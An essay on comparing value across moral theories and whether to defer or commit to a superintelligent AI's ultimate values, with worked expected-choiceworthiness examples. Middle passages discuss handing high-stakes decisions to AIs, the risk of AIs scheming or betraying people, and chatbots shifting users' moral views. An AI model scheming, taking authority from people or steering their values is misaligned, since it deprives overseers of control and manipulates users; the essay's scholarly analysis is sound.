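# Comparing Value Across Moral Theories and the Choice to Defer AI Value Decisions

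## The choice between deferring and committing

Moral theories disagree about which actions are right, and they may also disagree about how much is at stake in a choice. A person who is unsure which theory is correct, and who wants to give weight to more than one, seems to need a way to weigh a gain on one theory against a loss on another. From the sixteenth century onwards, Catholic theologians debated the related question of what to do when Church authorities disagree on a moral matter. Modern philosophers came to the subject late. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treat it at length.

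The problem now has a practical application. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, and whoever succeeds may have to decide what it should ultimately aim at. Committing means fixing the AI's ultimate values now, in a way that is hard to undo. Deferring means giving it a limited target, such as carrying out assigned tasks and accepting correction, and deciding its ultimate values later. Committing risks a mistake that nobody can correct. Deferring forgoes the good that an AI with the right values could have done in the meantime, and the people who eventually decide may choose worse than today's would. How much each of these drawbacks matters depends on which moral theory is correct, which is uncertain.

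### Proposals for deferring

The best-known proposal is the "long reflection", which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. Humanity would first reach a stable state, safe from catastrophe, and would then debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill describes the proposal in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gives the failure of earlier ideals as a reason to wait. Many of the perfect societies that writers have designed since Plato now look dystopian, and in every generation some people felt sure of answers that their descendants found obviously wrong. MacAskill expects the same to happen to any utopia that people design today. He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can still steer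 towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be.

The history is good evidence against confidence in any one blueprint, but it does not settle how much would be lost by waiting. Someone who holds a theory on which delay is very harmful could accept all of this evidence and still favour an early choice.

Much therefore depends on how long the wait is, and estimates have changed greatly. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 MacAskill spoke of perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview of perhaps a million years. Torges's impression is that by 2026 people in the field took seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough, assuming that AI would speed up reflection. Torges thinks this assumption conflates learning with changing one's values. AI can greatly speed up learning, which means coming to more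 accurate beliefs where there is a fact to find. But much of the long reflection would consist of people changing what they value, which happens only through their own experience and practice, at the pace of a human life. If an AI told someone that a wiser version of them would care about quite different things, that alone would not make them care about those things. If Torges is right, "deferring the decision" covers very different options, whose value will differ greatly under a theory that counts every year of delay as a loss.

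Somebody also has to start the wait. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests beginning small. The country that leads in AI might pause frontier development for one month, find that it needs another, and keep extending the pause with better advice each time. Or it might convene representatives of all countries to write a constitution for the world after advanced AI, and they might adopt a temporary one for a year while they continue. MacAskill points out that a world government can use the same mechanism to entrench itself, using ten years in power to secure twenty more, and those to secure forty. So a decision to defer may become a commitment that nobody chose.

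Designers can also avoid choosing an AI's values directly by specifying a process for arriving at them and leaving the AI to carry it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this approach in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "indirect normativity". One version, which Bostrom took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, directs the AI towards what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Indirect normativity falls between committing and deferring because it leaves the values open but fixes the procedure, and a bad procedure could be as hard to undo as a bad value.

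Other work associated with Forethought asks whether AI systems should take over the decision themselves. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post by Matthew Adelstein under his pen name, argues against locking in twenty-first-century moral beliefs and for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that keep revising their values as they reflect. One of its examples compares two views in population ethics. Totalism holds that a population is better the greater its total welfare, while critical-level theories hold that an extra happy life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Adelstein suggests that a world that is ideal on a critical-level theory might contain about 1% of the value attainable according to totalism, and that the totalist ideal might have negative value on a critical-level theory if its many inhabitants live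 below the threshold. The 1% is a guess, but the example illustrates how a commitment that is best on one plausible theory can be close to worthless on another.

Adelstein thinks that before any handover there should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and that the AIs should have real philosophical ability, be willing to change their minds, and have done well on lower-stakes decisions. Whether this counts as deferring depends on whether people could take control back. Adelstein discussed that on Forethought's podcast, where the alternative to a reversible handover was to "tie ourselves to the mast". *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) adds that the AIs might voluntarily return decisions to humans, and recommends keeping human institutions intact for that reason. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo 2026) separates trust from authority. People hand over trust when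 an AI could betray them if it chose to. They hand over authority when the AI acts on its own, or when a human nominally approves whatever it recommends. A developer could delegate many decisions to a system that remains too weak or too closely watched to betray anyone, and so leave the ultimate values open.

Torges also thinks that a handover does not avoid the original choice, because somebody must still pick which AI to hand over to. The candidates include one that pursues the moral facts, one that pursues what its user would come to value, and one that serves the user's present values.

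Something close to deferring already appears in the documents of at least one developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, traces most foreseeable safety failures to overtly or subtly harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values into good actions. Anthropic's announcement of the document, "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), gives not undermining appropriate human oversight general priority over ethics during the present phase of AI development, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The constitution does give the models a good deal of moral content, so it does not leave every value question to later generations, but the priority on oversight keeps that content open to correction. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead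 authors, defends a compatible view of the technical problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), where he rejects the idea that developers need to build AIs they would trust as "dictators-of-the-universe". If he is right, developers can build useful systems without first settling which ultimate values are correct.

### Moral uncertainty and its scales

None of these proposals addresses how much waiting is worth if some moral theories count heavily against it. Answering that requires a few terms, most of which MacAskill and colleagues define in their introduction. Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory is correct, even when the empirical facts are known. In their example, Alice can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but not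 how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know what she ought to do.

Alice's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to one moral theory. Some theories, called ordinal, rank the options but don't specify how much better one is than another. If an ordinal theory ranks the nets first, an even split of the money between the nets and the meal second, and the meal last, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent it correctly, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order.

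In an interval-scale theory, the differences between scores can also be compared with each other, although the unit and zero point are arbitrary. Suppose that on a demanding view of Alice's duties the meal scores 0, half-and-half 6 and the nets 10. Moving from the meal to half-and-half is an improvement of 6, and moving on to the nets is a further improvement of 4, so the first step matters one and a half times as much as the second. Multiplying every score by ten gives 0, 60 and 100. The steps become 60 and 40, but their ratio and the order of the options stay the same. Adding 7 to every score would also leave both unchanged. In the notation of MacAskill and colleagues, if the function CW represents an interval-scale theory, then so does k·CW + c, for any positive number k and any number c. The scores that end at 10 are therefore no more correct than the scores that end at 100.

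Some theories provide less information than an ordinal one because they leave certain options incomparable. Others provide more because they have a true zero, so one option can be twice as choiceworthy as another. Interval scales are enough to raise the full problem of comparing theories.

### Expected choiceworthiness

For choices under ordinary uncertainty about the facts, the standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up. MacAskill and colleagues defend the analogous rule for moral uncertainty as their default. The expected choiceworthiness of an option X is its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiplied by the credence in that theory and summed:

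EC(X) = p₁·CW₁(X) + p₂·CW₂(X) + … + pₙ·CWₙ(X)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(X) is X's score on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, motivate the general approach with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman (Anne) and a chimpanzee (Charlotte). The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100. Splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan is certain that welfare is additive, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. On the first view the three options (all to Anne, split, all to Charlotte) score 50, 49 and 0, and on the second they score 50, 98 and 100. The expected totals are 50, 73.5 and 50, so splitting comes out best,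 although each view ranks another option first. MacAskill and Ord argue that either of the other choices would be reckless.

Advocates of deferring can hope that their option resembles the split vial, which is slightly worse than the best option on every theory. But the sum is easy in Susan's case because both of her views measure welfare and differ only over whose welfare counts, so it is natural to treat a point of Anne's welfare as the same size on both.

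Alice's views have no such shared measure. Suppose she divides her credence equally between the demanding view and a self-regarding one, on which the meal scores 6, half-and-half 3 and the nets 0. The nets then have the highest expected total. Multiplying every score on the self-regarding view by ten would not change the content of that view.

| Alice's options | Demanding view | Self-regarding view | Expected total | Self-regarding view, times ten | Expected total |
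|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 0 | 6 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Half-and-half | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 30 | 18 |
| Nets | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The recommendation has changed from the nets to the meal, even though Alice has not changed her mind about anything. Under each view, the ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are the same as before.

Each CWᵢ in the formula can be replaced with kᵢ·CWᵢ + cᵢ, which represents the same theory. The total for X then becomes the sum of pᵢ·kᵢ·CWᵢ(X) plus the sum of pᵢ·cᵢ. The second sum is the same for every option, so it cannot affect which option ranks highest, and the theories do not need a common zero point. But each kᵢ in the first sum multiplies a credence, so writing a theory in units a tenth of the size has the same effect as making it count ten times as heavily. The formula therefore needs a common unit, meaning a claim about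 how large a difference on one theory is compared with a difference on another, and whether any such claim can be true is disputed. MacAskill and Ord accept this limitation, writing that without quantitative comparisons across theories, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule does not apply.

A note to Torges's essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* raises a more general doubt. Someone unsure which procedure of moral reflection to trust could average the results, as the formula averages theories, but would then have to choose a rule for averaging, which is "one more level of the same problem". The doubt also applies to averaging theories, but it does not show that every rule is equally arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues vary the rule according to what the theories supply, maximizing expected choiceworthiness where the expectation is well defined and using other methods where it is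 not.

### An invented table of four options

An example with invented numbers shows how this difficulty arises for AI. A developer is unsure between two interval-scale theories. T1 is a total-welfare view, on which the best future has the greatest sum of welfare. T2 is a view on which a future is good to the extent that people shape their lives and institutions for themselves. The developer has credence p in T1 and 1 − p in T2, and has four options.

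| Option | T1 (total welfare) | T2 (people's own choices) |
|---|---|---|
| A: commit to T1's values | 10 | 0 |
| B: commit to T2's values | 0 | 10 |
| S: lock in today's law and custom | 2 | 1 |
| D: defer | 4 | 9 |

Delay is a large loss on T1, because the AI is not filling the world with welfare during the wait and the eventual decision may go another way. T2 counts a period in which people deliberate about their future as already much of what matters, so the loss there is small, and D scores below 10 only because the result is not guaranteed. Each score for D covers everything the theory implies about deferring, including whatever people learn during the wait. A score of 0 marks the worst of the four options on that theory and does not mean that the result is worthless. Both columns run from 0 to 10 to make the table easier to read, not to imply that the two tens are equal in size, which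 would be a substantial moral claim.

Some conclusions need no common unit. D scores higher than S on both theories, so a developer does better to defer than to lock in today's arrangements, whatever their credences in T1 and T2. MacAskill and Ord make the same kind of argument about Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally but suspects that animal welfare might matter, so the risotto is better on one of her views and worse on none. A developer certain of T1 would choose A, and one certain of T2 would choose B, so any case for D over A and B must come from uncertainty about which theory is right.

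The unit matters in that case. A developer who defers instead of committing to T2's values gains 4 points on T1 and gives up 1 point on T2. The formula compares 4p with 1 − p, where p is the credence in T1, but the first quantity is in points of T1 and the second in points of T2. Even with a credence of one half in each theory, the developer can't tell which is larger without knowing how much a point on T1 is worth in points on T2.

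## What waiting is worth on a single theory

Deferring scores 4 on T1 and 9 on T2 in the developer's table. Each score combines the prospects for a good choice later with what is lost by not choosing now. The main reason to expect a better choice later is that people may learn something about ethics in the meantime. In the last chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues show how to calculate the value of such learning, using a method that decision analysts use to value information about ordinary facts.

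### The value of moral information

By moral information they mean anything that should change one's degree of belief in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision a person would make with it, minus that of the decision they would make without it:

V = Σⱼ qⱼ·maxₓ[Σᵢ pᵢⱼ·CWᵢ(X)] − maxₓ[Σᵢ pᵢ·CWᵢ(X)]

Here j runs over the possible results of an inquiry, qⱼ is the chance of each, pᵢⱼ is the credence in theory i after result j, and maxₓ gives the total for the best option. The formula assumes that the person will act on whatever conclusion they reach.

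Information is worth nothing if it could not change the choice. In one of the book's examples, Jonny can rent a beach stall for $10, and he will make $50 from ice cream if the sun shines and nothing if it rains. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so he will rent the stall. A perfect forecast would save him the $10 if it rains, which he expects half the time, so it is worth $5 to him. If he were too lazy to rent a stall in any weather, the forecast would be worth nothing.

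The book's main moral example concerns the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation could use it to buy 100,000 years of healthy human life (quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs) at $100 each. A campaign could instead use it to get 380 million laying hens out of cages, each for a life of about a year. She is 99% sure that this has no value, and gives 1% credence to the view that it is worth a hundredth of a QALY per hen, or 3.8 million QALYs in total. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 QALYs, so she should fund the Against Malaria Foundation.

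Suppose she could find out for certain which view is right. In 99% of cases she would make the same grant as before. In the other 1% she would switch and gain 3.7 million QALYs. The expected gain is 37,000 QALYs, which would cost $3.7 million through the malaria charity, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the answer, on top of her $10 million. If her budget is fixed, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it (3.7 ÷ 13.7) on finding out where the rest should go.

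Nobody can be certain about a disputed moral question, so the book also supposes that she can only survey the philosophical literature, where the weight of argument favours the right answer 90% of the time. The survey will then favour the hens in 10.8% of cases. This is the sum of the 0.9% in which hens matter and the survey is right, and the 9.9% in which they don't matter and it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences on new evidence, a favourable survey should raise her credence that hens matter from 1% to 8.3%. That is enough to switch the grant, because 8.3% of 3.8 million is well over 100,000.

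| Reliability of the inquiry | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence in the hens' case if it does | Most she should pay | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million | 27% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million | about 19% (18.5% in the book) |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million | 2.9% |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing | 0% |

A survey that is 70% reliable could more than double her credence that hens matter, to 2.3%. But 2.3% of 3.8 million is only about 87,000, so she would fund malaria whatever the survey found. On these numbers, the survey could change her decision only if it were more than about 73% reliable. A moderate amount of learning can therefore be worth nothing for a particular decision.

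The calculation assumes, as MacAskill and colleagues state, that a QALY has the same value on both views. Dividing every score on the pro-hen view by ten would not change the view's content, since a hen's year out of a cage would still be worth a hundredth of a QALY. But the most she should pay for certainty would fall from $3.7 million to about $370,000. So the result in the foundation example still depends on how the two theories are compared.

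The book's other example has the same feature, but involves time instead of money. Sophie can become a lawyer and support her family, or join an aid organisation and save a hundred strangers. She has 95% credence that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% credence that they matter equally. If helping her family has the same value on both views, she should be willing to give up as many as sixteen of her forty working years to learn the answer for certain.

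*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) gives an earlier version of the argument that deals directly with waiting. It considers someone who has 80% credence that adding people to the world is bad and 20% that it is good, by the same amount per person. This person might welcome human extinction. But if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, some 200 trillion people are still to come. Waiting 300 years to settle the question would add about 30 billion people, an expected loss of 24 billion units. It would also give a 20% chance of securing 200 trillion good lives, an expected gain of 40 trillion. The gain is more than 1,600 times the loss, so even a small chance of learning the answer would justify the wait.

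That result also depends on a common unit, since a life counts for the same amount on both views. It further requires that later decision-makers be able and willing to act on what they learn.

### The share kept by deferring

One quantity in the argument does not depend on a common unit. Take a single theory and measure deferring against two fixed points, with 0 for committing to the rival theory's values and 1 for committing to its own. The position of deferring between them is the share kept by deferring, d:

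d = [CW(D) − CW(rival's commitment)] ÷ [CW(own commitment) − CW(rival's commitment)]

Changing the theory's unit multiplies the numerator and denominator of d by the same number, and moving its zero point adds the same amount to every score, which cancels out. Neither change affects d, so two developers who disagree about how T1's stakes compare with T2's can still agree on d for each theory.

If the later choice can end only in one of the two commitments, an ending in the theory's own values contributes 1 and an ending in the rival's contributes 0. The average is then simply the chance of the right ending. Subtracting what the wait itself costs, as a share of the same gap, gives:

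d = (chance that the later choice ends in that theory's values) − (cost of delay)

| | T1 (total welfare) | T2 (people's own choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right ending | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Cost of delay | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Share kept by deferring (d) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Score of D on the table's 0–10 scale | 4 | 9 |

The 0.70 is the chance that the later choice ends in T1's values if T1 is the correct theory, and the 0.95 is the chance that it ends in T2's values if T2 is correct. The two need not add up to 1 because each is conditional on a different theory being correct. People wrongly settle on T2 in 30% of cases where T1 is correct, but wrongly settle on T1 in only 5% of cases where T2 is correct, perhaps because people who have spent years deliberating about their future come to prize deliberation. MacAskill and colleagues leave such unequal error rates out of their examples to keep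 the arithmetic simple. They leave open whether philosophical argument is more likely to make people judge a permissible action wrong or a wrong action permissible.

The loss from delay is an average over both endings. It includes lost time and any chance that the opportunity disappears before people use it. Better reflection does not reduce this loss, so even if people were certain to reach the truth, d could not exceed 0.70 on T1 or 0.95 on T2. On T1, deferring beats an immediate commitment to T2's values only if the chance of a right ending is above 0.30.

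The chances also show how much learning the table assumes. If the later choice were unrelated to the truth, the chance of ending in T1's values would be the same whichever theory was correct, and the two chances would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.65. Tossing a coin after a wait with the same losses would leave shares of 0.20 and 0.45. That is a large drop, and it matters because the decision can depend on the sum of the shares when no comparison is possible, as a later section explains.

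### What the wait costs

A cost of 0.30 is high for a theory that counts total welfare. If humanity's future lasts two million years, as MacAskill's figure has it, and welfare is spread evenly over that time, a wait of 300 years would lose 0.015% of the total, and the 10,000-year reflection he once spoke of would lose 0.5%. The loss from delay alone would reach 0.30 only after 600,000 years. Most of T1's cost in the table must therefore come from the danger that a war, an accident or a rival project ends the opportunity during the wait. A developer who thinks that danger is slight should put T1's cost close to zero and its share close to 0.70.

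Waiting can be much worse on theories that give weight only to people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reasons from such a view and compares developing superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and giving priority to the worse off shortens the best timeline further. In a note on the online version, he adds that he set aside the impersonal perspective, from which the aim is to minimize existential risk, and that an all-things-considered verdict would also depend on other factors.

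Bostrom considers a delay in building superintelligence at all, whereas a developer who defers has the system and gives it a limited target. That system could still work on medicine. The people Bostrom has in mind would then receive much of the benefit during the wait, and on his view, deferring would lose only the further benefit that an AI with settled values could add.

### Whether later judgment would be better

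Nobody has measured anything like the 0.70 and the 0.95. In 2014 MacAskill expected moral progress over the next few centuries because there had been progress in the past. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he co-wrote, is much more doubtful. The spread of liberal values may have been a single wave that could have gone differently, or a product of industrial economies or of pressure to conform for the sake of trade and peace. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect more progress after advanced AI. Present agreement is also weak evidence, because people mostly agree on things such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. The essay compares reflection to a partly random walk, in which two people who start at the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

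MacAskill estimates that the future's expected value, given survival, is 5–10% of what it could be. His estimate is for the future in general, not for a well-run deferral, but it suggests that 0.70 is optimistic.

The value of waiting also depends on whether there are moral facts to find. MacAskill argued in the thesis that subjectivists, who think that moral truth depends on what people would want on reflection, should expect to learn more from study, because they only have to work out their own values. Forethought replies in effect that different people would work out different things. Both claims can be true, because a developer who takes a year to think may learn a great deal about its own values, but deferring usually passes the choice to other people, whose reflection starts from different values. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* adds that some people's values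 may be under-defined, in which case the later choice may have no right answer.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to reflect better than people do, and suggests that governments might hand over power only if the leading companies' models all agree on a plan. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments*, Madur (2026) tested how far current models agree by giving five of them 100 moral scenarios, with and without a reasoning step. Without reasoning, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With reasoning, agreement on those 21 rose to 0.23, though the confidence interval for the increase included zero.

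Even that increase may overstate the effect of reasoning. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning, so they were likely to agree somewhat more on a second attempt. But the reasoning was brief, averaging 33 tokens (fragments of words) for one of the models, and longer reflection might have a larger effect. Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, and more often changed the ethical framework the model gave as its basis. The benchmark has no answer key, so agreement on it is not evidence that the models are right.

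How a question is asked also matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models' verdicts mostly survived superficial changes to a story but were highly sensitive to a change in its point of view. The procedure for eliciting the verdict caused the most reversals. Whoever designs the procedure for a later decision could therefore influence the result without changing the arguments.

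Somebody might also capture the reflection of the people who are supposed to decide. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory. The groups differed by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations straight afterwards and by 0.5 to 0.7 two weeks later. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to opinions on public policy.

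In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot shifted the same people's moral judgments in both directions. When it argued for strictness about acts that a participant had judged mildly wrong, average wrongness ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. When it argued for leniency about acts judged seriously wrong, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but the team reports control analyses that rule this out as the explanation. Participants found the chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they had not noticed its purpose.

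Both studies were small and used short conversations, and a society deliberating for years would hear from more than one chatbot. But in both, the direction of change depended on the chatbot's instructions, not on which view was correct. A later choice made that way would be worth no more than the coin toss.

Waiting could be worth less. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that later decision-makers can use the options we keep open well only if they have good values and insight. Most of the expected harm, however, lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than people could today. A commitment that is hard to undo would offer some protection against such agents. Suppose deferring carried a 10% chance that someone seizes the decision and brings about a result as far below the rival's commitment as the theory's own commitment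 is above it. The shares would fall from 0.40 to 0.23 on T1 and from 0.90 to about 0.70 on T2. The running table leaves this possibility out, so a developer who takes it seriously should use lower scores for D.

Values may also change without anyone directing the change. Bentham's Bulldog argues that over long periods the values that survive will be the ones that spread most efficiently, whether or not they are correct. This is a reason against deferring for centuries, though a short wait leaves less time for such change.

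Views could also stop changing altogether. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates personal AI assistants that learn from their users' past preferences, and identifies value lock-in and a collapse in the variety of norms as the main risks. The simulations show how this could happen but not how likely it is. If it did happen, deferring would bring the drawbacks of delay without the learning, as with Jonny's forecast.

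### Learning or overconfidence

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people use experience to estimate how reliable reflection is. Someone who has studied ethics for some months can count how often they changed their mind and estimate how much their decisions improved as a result. Someone who hasn't studied ethics can use other people's records. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may show overconfidence. A person who swings from near-certainty in one view to near-certainty in another may have overreacted to both sets of arguments and learned little.

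They accept that people are often overconfident about morality and react too strongly to new considerations. But they argue that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They also argue that people who study moral philosophy meet a strictly larger range of arguments than they otherwise would. Some beliefs, such as that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, are more common among philosophers than among the public.

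The comparison with philosophers is weak evidence of learning, because people who already lean towards such views may be more likely to become philosophers. The point about bias is stronger, but it shows only that counting changes of mind could mislead in either direction. Participants in the chatbot experiments also changed their minds and kept their new views for at least two weeks, so a simple tally would count them as having learned. The argument from a larger range of evidence does not apply to them in the same way, because the chatbot chose which side they heard. To justify a figure like 0.70, a developer would therefore need to know how the wait will be organised, especially whether the people who make the later choice will hear the best case for each theory.

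## Whether strength of reasons can be compared across theories

However well a developer organises the wait, deferring instead of committing to T2's values gains 4 points on T1 and loses 1 point on T2. Comparing the gain with the loss requires an exchange rate, k, the number of T1 points that one T2 point is worth. The next section covers how the verdict changes with k. Some philosophers think no value of k could be correct, because there is no fact about how strong a reason on one moral theory is compared with a reason on another.

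### The case against comparison

The most general argument concerns units. MacAskill and colleagues, who credit it to the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, present it in steps like these.

1. Within a single theory, the sizes of the gaps between options come from how the theory ranks gambles. If a guarantee of one option ranks level with a coin toss between a better option and a worse one, it lies halfway between them.
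2. If a ranking of gambles meets certain standard conditions (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms), it fixes every option's score once someone has chosen a unit and a zero point. It does not fix the unit or the zero point.
3. There is nothing more to strength of reasons, on a given theory, than this ranking.
4. It is therefore meaningless to call a unit on one theory larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another.

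In the developer's table, the score of 9 for deferring on T2 means that deferring ranks level with a gamble that has a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of A. On T1, deferring ranks level with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Each of these rankings concerns only one theory. A gamble that linked the two theories would have to offer something like a 50% chance that T1 is true, and no such gamble exists, because a random process can't make a moral theory true. Anyone who accepts step 3 therefore has no way left to fix k, but defenders of comparison deny that step.

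A natural response is to look for something two theories agree on and use it as the common unit. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli once proposed such a rule. If two theories agree about the ratio between two gaps in value, the rule treats each gap as the same size on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues test it on two similar theories. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, in this example by taking the square root of the years each person lives. Annie and Betty are both 16. A rescuer can save both, only Annie, or neither, and each person saved will live nine more years.

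On both theories, the step from saving nobody to saving Annie is as large as the step from saving Annie to saving both, so the rule applies. Each step is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty are 64, the utilitarian step is still 9, but the prioritarian step is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian units (the book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18). In general, the rate at age a is √(a + 9) + √a, which is 3 for a newborn and rises with age. Two theories cannot have several exchange rates at once, so the rule is false, and Sepielli has withdrawn it.

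Sceptics argue that no particular age is the one at which the theories really agree, so nothing seems to determine whether prioritarianism gives more weight than utilitarianism to the badly off, less weight to the well off, or some of both. They conclude more broadly that if theories this similar are hard to match, there seems little hope of matching utilitarianism with virtue ethics. This last step is weak because the example refutes a rule based only on ratios, and a rule based on why prioritarians favour the worse off might do better.

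Even a natural-looking match between theories can have strange results. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), imagines someone who is unsure whether total or average welfare matters and who can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the policy adds 6 billion units on the total view, since 24 billion people at one half make 12 billion. On the average view it loses half a unit. If one unit of total welfare is worth the same as one unit of average welfare, the policy has higher expected choiceworthiness unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. Hedden thinks this is crazy. Philosophers call it swamping when a theory with very high stakes determines the choice even though the person is almost certain that the theory is false.

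Choosing a different unit changes where the problem arises but doesn't remove it. Suppose the two views agree about the value of making one person happier in a population of 6 billion. A unit of average welfare is then worth 6 billion units of total welfare, and the person should reject the policy if they are more than two-thirds sure of the average view. That threshold sounds reasonable, but the same unit gives extreme thresholds for other population sizes. If the same halving of happiness brought the population to 6 trillion, they would have to be about 99.9% sure of the average view to reject the policy. If it brought the population only to 12.006 billion, they would have to be about 99.9% sure of the total view to accept it. Hedden concludes that no choice of scale avoids swamping, because the average view will swamp the total view for small population increases and the total view will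 swamp the average view for large ones.

### Comparisons that seem easy

MacAskill and colleagues reply with cases in which comparison seems straightforward. In some, the views differ on only one issue. Killing an animal is a much more serious wrong if animals have the same rights as humans than if they don't. If the philosopher Peter Singer is right about duties to the poor, the reasons to give to charity are much stronger than if he is wrong. The views agree on everything else, which provides a common scale for comparing them.

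In other cases, as in Susan's, the doctor with one vial, the two theories differ only over whose welfare counts. A utilitarian who counts only humans and one who counts every sentient creature agree about all choices that affect only humans, so saving a human life seems to matter equally on both theories.

People also make such comparisons in ordinary talk, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, or that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that these claims may rest on strength of preference. If Laura is conscientious, her wish not to steal has grown in proportion to how wrong she thinks stealing is. This assumes that strengths of preference can be compared between people and over time, which some economists dispute.

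A sceptic could answer that such talk is only about rank. Perhaps James places extramarital sex between jaywalking and lying, while Jane places it between lying and murder, and neither claim needs a shared unit. MacAskill and colleagues respond that ranks cannot explain why hedging seems sensible. Someone who thinks that eating factory-farmed chicken is probably fine but might be seriously wrong seems to have a reason to order something else. The strength of that reason depends on how bad the wrong would be, which cannot be read off a ranking. A sceptic who rejects hedging altogether will not be persuaded, but must then explain away both the talk of comparison and the habit of hedging.

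Swamping needs a separate reply. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, even a small chance of that would have dominated any decision about the test, but nobody would have concluded that destroying the planet was less bad than it seemed. MacAskill and colleagues similarly say that a moral theory should count for more if more is at stake on it, and that any trouble with tiny chances of enormous stakes is a problem for decision theory in general.

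The reply is right that the swamping argument cannot show that exchange rates are meaningless, because Hedden's percentage depends on one. The argument shows at most that certain exchange rates, combined with expected choiceworthiness, give advice that is hard to accept. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept such advice in the case of average and total welfare.

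### Scepticism

James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson with Olle Torpman have argued that comparisons between theories are never possible. John Broome thinks they are almost never possible. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018) rejects this conclusion but illustrates the reason for it with an example. Someone who divides their credence equally between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent must decide whether to kill one person to save several. Suppose the right threshold for killing were seven lives saved. It is hard to imagine what could make seven correct instead of six or twelve, or how anyone could find out.

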